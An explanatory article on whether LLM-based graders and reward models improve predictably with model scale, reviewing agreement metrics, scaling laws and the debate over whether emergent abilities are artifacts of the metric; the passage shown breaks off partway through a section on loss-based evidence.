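# Do LLM-based graders improve reliably with model scale? What the emergent-abilities debate implies for testing them

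## Model graders, scale and tasks a model was not trained on

A model grader is a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work, such as pupils' essays, answers to mathematics problems, summaries, or the outputs of other language models. Researchers also call it a judge or an evaluator. Developers use graders to rank competing chatbots and to supply the training signal for new ones, largely because human grading is slow and expensive.

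People who use model graders often assume that a larger model grades better. This is plausible, but a dispute over "emergent abilities" complicates it. Some researchers hold that certain abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. Others hold that the suddenness comes from how researchers measure those abilities. Which view is right affects whether anyone can predict how a large grader will behave by testing a small one.

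### What a grader receives and returns

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), an early systematic study of model graders, describes three set-ups that cover most uses. In single-answer grading, the grader receives a question and one answer and returns a score. Given "Why is the sky blue?" and a paragraph about scattered sunlight, it might return 8 out of 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives a question and two answers, such as two drafts of the same cover letter, and returns "first", "second" or "tie". In reference-guided grading, the prompt also contains a solution to check against. If a pupil answers 12 and the reference solution gives 14, the grader can return "incorrect" without solving the problem itself.

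In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six chatbots make 15 pairs per question and sixty make 1,770. Single-answer grading avoids this, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift when the grader changes. Reference answers help most on subjects where the grader itself is prone to error. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt. It did so in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had produced earlier without seeing the candidate answers. Because the set-up can change the same model's error rate this much, any comparison of graders by size has to hold the set-up fixed.

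GPT-4 in that study was a prompted grader, meaning a general model told in its prompt how to grade, with no training on grading data. These prompts vary. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing graders, includes one that only asks for the preferred response and another that has the model write its own reference answer and then analyze both responses before giving a verdict. The benchmark also covers preference models, which many papers call reward models. Developers train a preference model on pairs of answers to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. In use, it scores one answer at a time. If two replies to a customer's complaint receive 1.3 and −0.4, the first is preferred.

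### Measuring agreement

To find out how good a grader is, researchers compare its output with reference labels, usually from people. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which the two match:

P = (number of items with matching labels) / (number of items)

This is easy to read and easy to inflate. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are correct according to the reference labels. A grader that returns "correct" every time reaches 90% agreement and has detected nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

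κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Here E is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, the share of items the grader gives that label is multiplied by the share the reference gives it, and E is the sum of these products. For the grader that always returns "correct", E = 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and kappa is 0. A second grader that passes 85 of the 90 correct answers and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones also has 90% agreement, but its E is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its kappa is about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

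For numerical scores, many studies report the Pearson correlation. With g for the grader's score on an item and h for the human score, and with sums running over all items:

r = Σ(g − mean g)(h − mean h) / √[Σ(g − mean g)² × Σ(h − mean h)²]

The correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, so a grader that gives every essay exactly two points more than the teacher has a correlation of 1 but a percent agreement of zero. Such a grader would work for ranking essays, which requires only the right order, but not for deciding which essays pass, which requires the right level.

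### Reliable graders and reliable improvement

A reliable grader is both consistent and correct, and these two senses of "reliable" are easy to confuse. A grader is consistent if its verdict stays the same when someone repeats the question or swaps the order of the two answers, and correct if its verdict matches a trustworthy label. For example, a grader that always picks the longer answer is consistent but often wrong.

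Improvement with scale is reliable if the next larger model in a series can be counted on to grade better, preferably by an amount that could have been estimated from the smaller models. This is different from the reliability of a single grader, and neither implies the other. A very large model could grade very well even if accuracy stalled, dipped and then jumped as the models in its series got larger. A series could also improve steadily from a kappa of 0.05 to 0.20, which is still too low for a teacher to use any of its models.

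### Scale and pretraining loss

Scale refers to the number of parameters (adjustable values) in a model, the amount of its training data and the computation used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The three usually grow together, but not always. DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's Gopher but took similar computation to train. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and conclude that no single number captures scale.

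What scale changes most predictably is pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Over a wide range, loss follows a power law in training computation C:

L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L₀ is the loss that would remain however much computation was used, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants a and b are fitted to measurements. The curve is smooth, with diminishing returns. If b were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove about 11% of the gap between the current loss and L₀, and another tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what remained. According to Wei, Tay and colleagues, researchers have traced such curves over more than seven orders of magnitude. Similar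 laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data.

Power laws for loss describe only how well a model predicts text. To forecast how accurately it will grade essays, researchers must separately establish how grading accuracy relates to loss.

### Why a newer release is not a test of scale

If a company's later models agree with people more than its earlier ones do when grading, size may not be the reason, because data and training method also change between releases. Developers also often don't disclose model sizes; OpenAI, for example, published no parameter count for GPT-4.

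Recent disclosures suggest that size may matter less than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train.

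Pretraining loss does not settle the matter either, because it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good outputs. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures from Kaplan's charts. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). As Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, the two companies measure loss on different datasets and the index scores come from different test configurations, so comparisons are safer within a company than between them. Even so, if grading improved after someone replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7, they could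 not attribute the improvement to a stronger pretrained model.

Outside estimates are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that, because of better software, developers each year need about a sixth of the training computation for the same capability. Over two years that compounds to a factor of about 36, enough to outweigh most differences in size between neighboring models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured two sources of software gains by training small models with combinations of each year's public datasets and public model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and they caution that careful selection of data may matter less for large models.

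A cleaner test compares models from one family that were trained in similar ways and differ mainly in parameter count. Google's Flan-T5 is one such family. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalog of model families, lists it at 80 million, 250 million, 780 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. If grading improves from the smallest model to the largest, size is at least the leading explanation.

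### Why researchers expected larger graders to be better

Most general models received no explicit training in prompted grading. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and marking an essay against a rubric is at best a rare by-product. (Outsiders usually cannot check what went into the later stages of a commercial model's training, so "untrained" is partly an assumption.) The case for larger graders therefore relied on a broader finding, based mostly on two techniques, that larger models did better on tasks outside their training.

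The first is few-shot prompting, which GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, made popular. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, followed by the new case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. For grading, the examples might be three marked essays followed by an unmarked one. On many tasks this worked much better in large models than in small ones, and on some it hardly worked at all below a certain size. It can also make a grader more consistent. When Zheng and colleagues added three sample judgments to GPT-4's prompt, the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the two answers were swapped rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, in a deliberately hard test with near-identical answers. They warned that more consistent verdicts may not be more accurate.

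The second technique is instruction tuning, in which developers train a pretrained model further on many tasks phrased as instructions, hoping it will then follow instructions for tasks it was not trained on. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tested this at Google with a 137-billion-parameter model. They rewrote 62 datasets as instructions, with ten phrasings each, and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. A dataset counted as unseen only if the tuning had included nothing from its cluster, so a model tested on logical entailment had not been tuned on any entailment data. The tuned model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in its prompt.

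They then repeated the tuning at five sizes. It substantially improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They tentatively suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. A grading prompt is an instruction for an unseen task, so the result seemed to imply that this tuning would improve grading only in very large models. However, they tested no model between 8 and 68 billion parameters, so the experiment could not show at what size the tuning starts to help.

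The size at which instruction tuning starts to help also depends on how the model is built and trained. In their survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues list 68 billion parameters as that size, but note that Sanh and colleagues soon obtained the same instruction-following in much smaller T5 models. T5 is an older Google family with a different architecture, in which one part of the network encodes the input and another writes the output. *The Flan Collection* (2023) reports results for T5 models of five sizes, tuned on up to 1,873 tasks. Performance on unseen tasks kept rising as training tasks were added, except in the smallest model, which peaked early. The second-smallest has about 250 million parameters, a thirtieth as many as the 8-billion-parameter model that tuning had harmed two years before. The two experiments measured slightly different things, since the later one tested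 the gain from adding tasks and the earlier one tested the gain over no tuning. Still, the results suggest that 68 billion parameters is not a fixed requirement for following unfamiliar instructions, including grading instructions.

### GPT-4 and human votes in 2023

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues published the result that did most to establish prompted grading. The grader they tested was GPT-4, which current systems have long since overtaken. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 compared the answers in pairs, and so did 58 people, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers defined agreement between two kinds of grader as the probability that one chosen at random from each kind would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

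GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on the first part of each question, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. When GPT-4 and a person disagreed, the researchers showed the person GPT-4's reasoning. People found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

The 85% figure excludes ties. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever its verdict flipped. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. Chance agreement also falls, from 50% to 33%, and a kappa-style correction gives GPT-4 about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Agreement rose with the performance gap between the chatbots, from about 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones.

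Zheng and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with two weaker graders, Anthropic's Claude and GPT-3.5, on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. When ties were included, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. GPT-4's lead grew from three or four points to ten or eleven because the weaker graders gave a firm verdict far less often. These results don't isolate the effect of size, since the graders came from two companies and also differed in data and training.

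## Sudden abilities and the objection that the metric creates them

If grading accuracy stays at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then jumps, a developer who tests only small models may not predict the jump. In 2022 researchers collected dozens of reported jumps in ability, a few of them on scoring tasks. A year later others argued that many of these jumps came from the metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a score.

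### What counts as an emergent ability

In their 2022 survey, Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones lack it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not have predicted it. When performance is plotted against training computation, it stays near chance up to some point and then rises well above chance. This definition combines two claims, that the rise is sudden and that it was unpredictable. The first can be true without the second, since a steep rise can still follow a known curve.

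Arithmetic is the best-known example. The test comes from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tasks, and covers addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

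Word in Context is a harder case. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the bank lent her money" and "we sat on the bank", so guessing gives 50%. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, at up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did no better than guessing when the prompt held one example. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. This proved unnecessary, because PaLM, a later Google model that also reads in one direction, beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would have led to the mistaken conclusion, which some experts reached, that the models did not need to be larger.

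The model size at which a jump occurs depends on more than the task. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

### Scoring tasks among the reported jumps

Three entries in the survey's table of emergent abilities involve scoring. The ability to classify online comments as toxic or harmless appears at 7.1 billion parameters in DeepMind's Gopher family. The ability to check facts better when given reference material appears at the same size. The ability of a model to judge its own answers, using a method called P(True), appears at 52 billion.

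These sizes are imprecise. The Gopher models in the survey have 417 million, 1.4 billion, 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, so a threshold of 7.1 billion means only that the ability appeared somewhere between 1.4 and 7.1 billion.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced a measure called P(True). Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. The researchers then repeat the question, show the model "Sydney" as the proposed answer and ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to option (A), which the researchers read directly instead of having the model write a verdict. A value of 0.15 would mean that the model gives its own answer a 15% chance of being correct.

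They tested this on four pretrained models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, mathematics word problems, programming and predicting the last word of a passage. Self-evaluation improved with size in almost all cases. Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this gap widened as models grew.

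Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) usually stayed near 0.5 and was poorly calibrated. (A grader is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct.) Including twenty examples improved calibration considerably. Models of every size were also worse at telling right from wrong among their own answers than among a smaller model's. This may be because a model's own answers are close to the limit of what it can distinguish, or because it is overconfident about them.

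Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it brings no benefit below a certain size, even if the underlying skill has been improving all along. They list P(True) at 52 billion parameters because only the largest model showed an advantage over the usual way of measuring calibration, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to a list of answer options. The entry does not mean that smaller models were unable to grade themselves, since Kadavath and colleagues mostly found gradual improvement.

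They also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand according to how performance changed with size. Those that resemble grading are spread across the categories:

| BIG-Bench task | Pattern reported in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Fact checker; self-evaluation tutoring | Jump in GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| VitaminC fact verification | Jump only in PaLM |
| Factuality of summary | Above chance, but unrelated to size |
| HHH alignment; salient translation error detection | No model above chance |

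HHH alignment asks which of several replies is most helpful, honest and harmless, so it is the closest of these tasks to pairwise comparison. No model beat chance on it in 2022. A year later, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of untied comparisons, though the questions were different. A sudden gain from scale would explain this, but so would GPT-4's additional training on instructions and human preferences.

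### How exact match turns a gradual gain into a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered another explanation. They argued that a researcher can often make a jump appear or disappear by scoring the same outputs with a different metric. Their argument starts from the power law for loss. Let ℓ be a model's average loss per token on the task and N its number of parameters. For illustration, they assume that

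ℓ(N) = (N / c)^α, with α < 0

where c and α are constants. The loss falls smoothly as N grows. Because the loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, that probability also rises smoothly:

p(N) = e^(−ℓ(N))

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the researcher uses exact match, which gives credit only if every token is correct. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of credit is the product of L equal probabilities:

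exact match ≈ p^L = e^(−L × ℓ(N))

For an answer of ten tokens this gives the following:

| Accuracy per token, p | Exact match, p¹⁰ | Expected wrong tokens, 10 × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Raising p from 0.70 to 0.80 adds only 8 percentage points to exact match. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 24, and raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55. The number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to the gain in p, so a plot of wrong tokens shows steady progress, while a plot of exact match for the same outputs shows a nearly flat line followed by a steep climb.

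The formula also predicts where the climb occurs. Exact match reaches about 37% when the loss per token has fallen to 1/L, so scores on longer answers climb at larger model sizes. One-token answers avoid this distortion because p¹ is just p.

The accuracies for three-digit addition allow a rough check of whether exact-match scoring could make steady improvement look like acceleration. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the accuracy per answer. The whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters then imply per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling in size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 between 13 and 175 billion. Whole-answer accuracy accelerates instead, from about 6 percentage points per doubling to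 about 19. Exact match could therefore account for the apparent acceleration, at least on these three points.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that treating errors as independent is a simplification. For example, a forgotten carry can spoil more than one digit. They defend the formula by noting that it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

### Test sets too small to detect rare successes

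A second cause in their account is the size of the test. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 has a true exact-match rate of about 0.1% on ten-token answers, so it will score zero on 100 questions about nine times in ten. A better model, at 0.6 per token, succeeds six times as often but will still score zero more than half the time. If both score zero, the researcher would record no ability in either model and no improvement between them. They would need about 3,100 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from the weaker model.

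Having too few large models has a similar effect. If a family has one model at 7 billion parameters and the next at 175 billion, even a gradual improvement between them will look like a single step.

Later researchers have tried to remove the limit on resolution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that draws answers repeatedly until one passes. This estimates the success rate on each question, however low, and the method's developers could predict those rates from small models.

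### GPT-3 arithmetic, scored in two ways

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, the model family with the most prominent jump. They had access to four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt.

When the correct answer had four or five digits, performance under exact match jumped as models got larger. The researchers then kept the same outputs but changed the metric to token edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer. Performance then improved gradually with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. Longer answers also lowered the scores roughly as the formulas predict, geometrically for exact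 match and about linearly for edit distance.

Berti and colleagues dispute this reading. They find the edit-distance curves irregular for several answer lengths and object that the match between formula and data is only "qualitative", without error bounds or statistical tests. They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic ability. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 is one token away from the correct one but off by 7,000.

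This last objection is fair as a complaint about usefulness, since arithmetic answers that are usually one digit off are of little use. But it does not explain where the jump comes from. Even if edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic skill, it can still show that the outputs were changing before exact-match accuracy changed.

They also object to the graph that supports the claim about larger test sets. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks like one more regular step. They argue that such a rise is a jump on any axis. The two sides are partly answering different questions. A logarithmic axis is suitable for checking whether small models already had a measurable success rate from which someone could extrapolate, but not for judging whether the final rise was large enough to matter to a user. The graph also has only four points, and the 175-billion-parameter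 model is 26 times the size of the next smaller one, so the graph cannot show how gradual the rise was between those two models.

### Counting jumps across BIG-Bench

The second test covered many model families at once. If the jumps belonged to the tasks, Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned, they should appear under any reasonable metric. To look for them, they used a formula from the BIG-Bench project:

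emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step)

The score is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. A high score means that most differences in results between neighboring model sizes were small compared with the total change. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics for BIG-Bench tasks showed possible emergence.

They then examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had annotated by hand. The jumps appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of them. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

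Berti and colleagues consider the first count's cut-off, an emergence score of 100, too strict. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump, but the emergence score is only 8.5. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared step is 100, and the score is the full range of 85 points divided by the square root of 100. On a scale from 0 to 100, a series can reach a score of 100 only if its typical step is one point or less. This criticism seriously weakens the figure of 5 in 39, but not the figure of 92%, which comes from the hand-annotated list and involves no cut-off.

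The 92% figure is informative only when compared with how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics overall, because a very common metric will appear often among the jumps whatever causes them.

Rescoring provides more direct evidence. LaMDA's probabilities were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could take tasks on which its score jumped under multiple-choice grade and apply the Brier score instead. For a question with two possible outcomes, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct outcome, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Berti and colleagues point out that this covers only three tasks, since a fourth had shown no jump originally.

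The Brier score can mislead as well. When Kadavath and colleagues used it to assess P(True) on programming problems, it did not improve with model size. The smallest models' programs almost always failed, so a small model could score well just by giving every program a low probability. A continuous metric removes the effect of a cut-off, but the resulting curve may still not track skill.

Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that some of the jumps may be coincidence. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, or some 88,000 combinations, so a few of the curves are likely to look like jumps by chance.

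### Jumps on demand in image models

For their third test, they produced jumps in neural networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, trained on CIFAR100, a standard set of small photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a new metric, the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off. For some cut-offs, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly in the larger networks.

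Two further experiments tested image classification. In one, transformers, the type of network behind language models, learned to label handwritten characters from a dataset called Omniglot. In the other, an older type of network learned to label handwritten digits. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size in both. The gradual rise became a jump when the researchers gave credit only if the network correctly labeled every image in a group of up to five. This is the same p^L effect, with L counting images instead of tokens.

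Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the general principle behind these examples. Suppose a model of scale s has an underlying score z = a × log s + b. A metric that records 1 when z exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise will jump at one scale, although z itself rises smoothly.

Zhao describes how averaging over easy and hard questions can also produce a misleading curve. On a test with equal numbers of each, a small model might get 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, a medium model 70% and 30%, and a large model 75% and 65%. The averages are 50%, 50% and 70%, so overall accuracy seems to stall and then leap, even though accuracy on the hard questions rises at each step. Zhao therefore recommends splitting results by difficulty, varying the prompt and using a continuous score before accepting a claim of emergence.

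The image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that large models may well have emergent abilities and that their argument applies to some previous claims. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied several of the original examples, including Word in Context.

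### Rising probabilities and jumps with partial credit

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument in 2022. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped with scale, and measured the loss on the correct answers as well as the usual scores. Below about 10²² FLOPs, or 27 billion parameters, the usual scores were close to chance, but the loss improved on all six tasks. The probability that small models assigned to the correct answers was therefore rising with scale before the models could produce those answers.

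They did not conclude that the jumps were artifacts. On the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve also bent at the model size where the score began to rise sharply, so the improvement seems to have sped up there. They also could not use the loss to predict where the jump would come. A smooth loss curve is of limited help for forecasting a model's performance until there is also a rule for converting loss into the score that matters.

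If exact-match scoring caused the jumps, partial credit should remove them. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with metrics that reward partly correct text, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, and performance still jumped on all three. Berti and colleagues cite this result, and a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, as evidence that some discontinuities are real.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words that an output shares with a reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four results, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. A three-word output that matches its reference perfectly can score zero because it contains no run of four words. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU and a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the error rate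 per token rose slightly. They give no similar analysis of BLEURT, which is a trained model, so the result for that metric is still unexplained.

Classification tasks are a more serious problem for the objection. Wei and colleagues report jumps on Word in Context, TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods) and MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects), which all have short answers from a fixed list. These answers don't require a long string of correct tokens and can't be partly correct, so Wei and colleagues concluded that a lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation.

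Recent reviewers mostly take a middle position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. As evidence that does not depend on a cut-off, Berti and colleagues cite jumps at particular levels of pretraining loss and large differences between training runs of the same size.

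### Why multiple choice is a separate case

The formula p^L cannot explain a jump on a question that a model answers with a single letter. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues identified why performance on such questions is hard to predict. They studied five model families, with no model above 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

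On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to the correct option out of everything it could have written. The evaluation software keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. It then selects the most probable option and records 1 if that option is correct and 0 if not.

For each question and model family, the researchers calculated how closely the result at each step correlated with training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. After rescaling, only about 40% did. Converting to accuracy lowered the correlations further. Correlations fell in the same order in more than 80% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and statistic that they checked.

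Rescaling makes accuracy harder to predict because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If the other three options have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly. If one of them has 0.5, it answers incorrectly. To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to know how the probability of every option, right or wrong, will change with scale. Those changes do not average out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong option to another affects accuracy only when one of them is competing with the right answer.

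Wei and colleagues had seen signs of this in their three classification tasks. As LaMDA grew, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect options moved together until a certain size, when they separated and accuracy rose substantially.

The 2024 result also qualifies the earlier advice to use continuous metrics, because a curve without jumps can still be hard to extrapolate. The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, but it barely improved predictability in the 2024 study because it too depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

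Better data may help with this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites DataDecide, a 2025 project that trained models of 14 sizes on 25 different collections of text. Using measures based on probabilities, its researchers found that MMLU, ARC and three other benchmarks were over 80% predictable from models trained with 0.01% of the target computation. But their aim was to choose the best collection of training text, and ranking collections is easier than forecasting a model's accuracy.

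A grader that chooses between two answers faces a two-option multiple-choice question. Suppose that the first answer is better, and consider three sizes of one model, with invented figures:

| Model | Probability of "first" | Probability of "second" | Rescaled share for "first" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 | Wrong |
| Medium | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.45 | Wrong |
| Large | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.53 | Right |

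The probability of the correct verdict rises fifteenfold from the small model to the medium one, mostly because the medium model has learned to reply in the requested format. Its verdict is still wrong because the probability of the incorrect answer, "second", rises almost as much. With only two options, the verdict is correct when the correct answer's share of their combined probability exceeds 0.5, and that share changes by only 0.13 across all three sizes.

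Accuracy over a whole test can rise suddenly or gradually, depending on how these shares are distributed. If most pairs have a share just under 0.5, a small improvement in the grader can flip many verdicts at once. If the shares are widely spread, the same improvement flips only a few. A developer who records the probabilities as well as the verdicts can tell which case applies to a small grader, but still has to estimate how both probabilities will change in a larger one.

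## Evidence for sudden gains that does not depend on the metric

Since 2024, researchers have reported abrupt gains that remain under continuous metrics, which suggests that cut-offs in the metric don't cause every jump. Some of these gains begin at a particular pretraining loss, and others occur in some training runs but not in otherwise identical ones. None of these studies tested graders, but their results affect how much researchers can infer from testing one grader at each model size.

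### Plotting performance against loss instead of size

Plotting performance against model size is awkward because a small model trained on more text can match a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted performance against pretraining loss instead. They trained more than 30 models from scratch, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same training text, architecture and tokenization method. They tested the models on twelve datasets, six in English and six in Chinese.

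The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a checkpoint (a saved copy) of each model about every 43 billion tokens. When they plotted performance against loss on each dataset, the points from all three models fell on the same curve, so models with equal loss performed equally well whatever their size. The same largely held among the smaller models, and among Meta's LLaMA models of four sizes, whose figures the researchers read off published charts.

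On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. The answer format does not seem to explain the difference, because performance on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice prompts much like MMLU's, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the four datasets are simply harder.

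They propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With 0 standing for chance level, performance is then

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f(L) grows as the loss L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as L₀ + (c / N)^α, where L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Setting this equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

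N* = c × (η − L₀)^(−1/α)

More training text lowers L₀, so a smaller model can reach the threshold loss. If α were 0.3 and L₀ fell from 1.7 to 1.6, N* would shrink by almost half. This could help explain why PaLM beat chance on some tasks at 62 billion parameters while LaMDA did not at 137 billion. Losses measured on different text or with different tokens are not directly comparable, however, so this explanation is hard to check and the threshold of 2.2 cannot be applied to another model family.

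### Why a better Brier score may reflect no skill

To test the metric objection, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. The turning point remained under both. The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but they argue that this was not a gain in skill.

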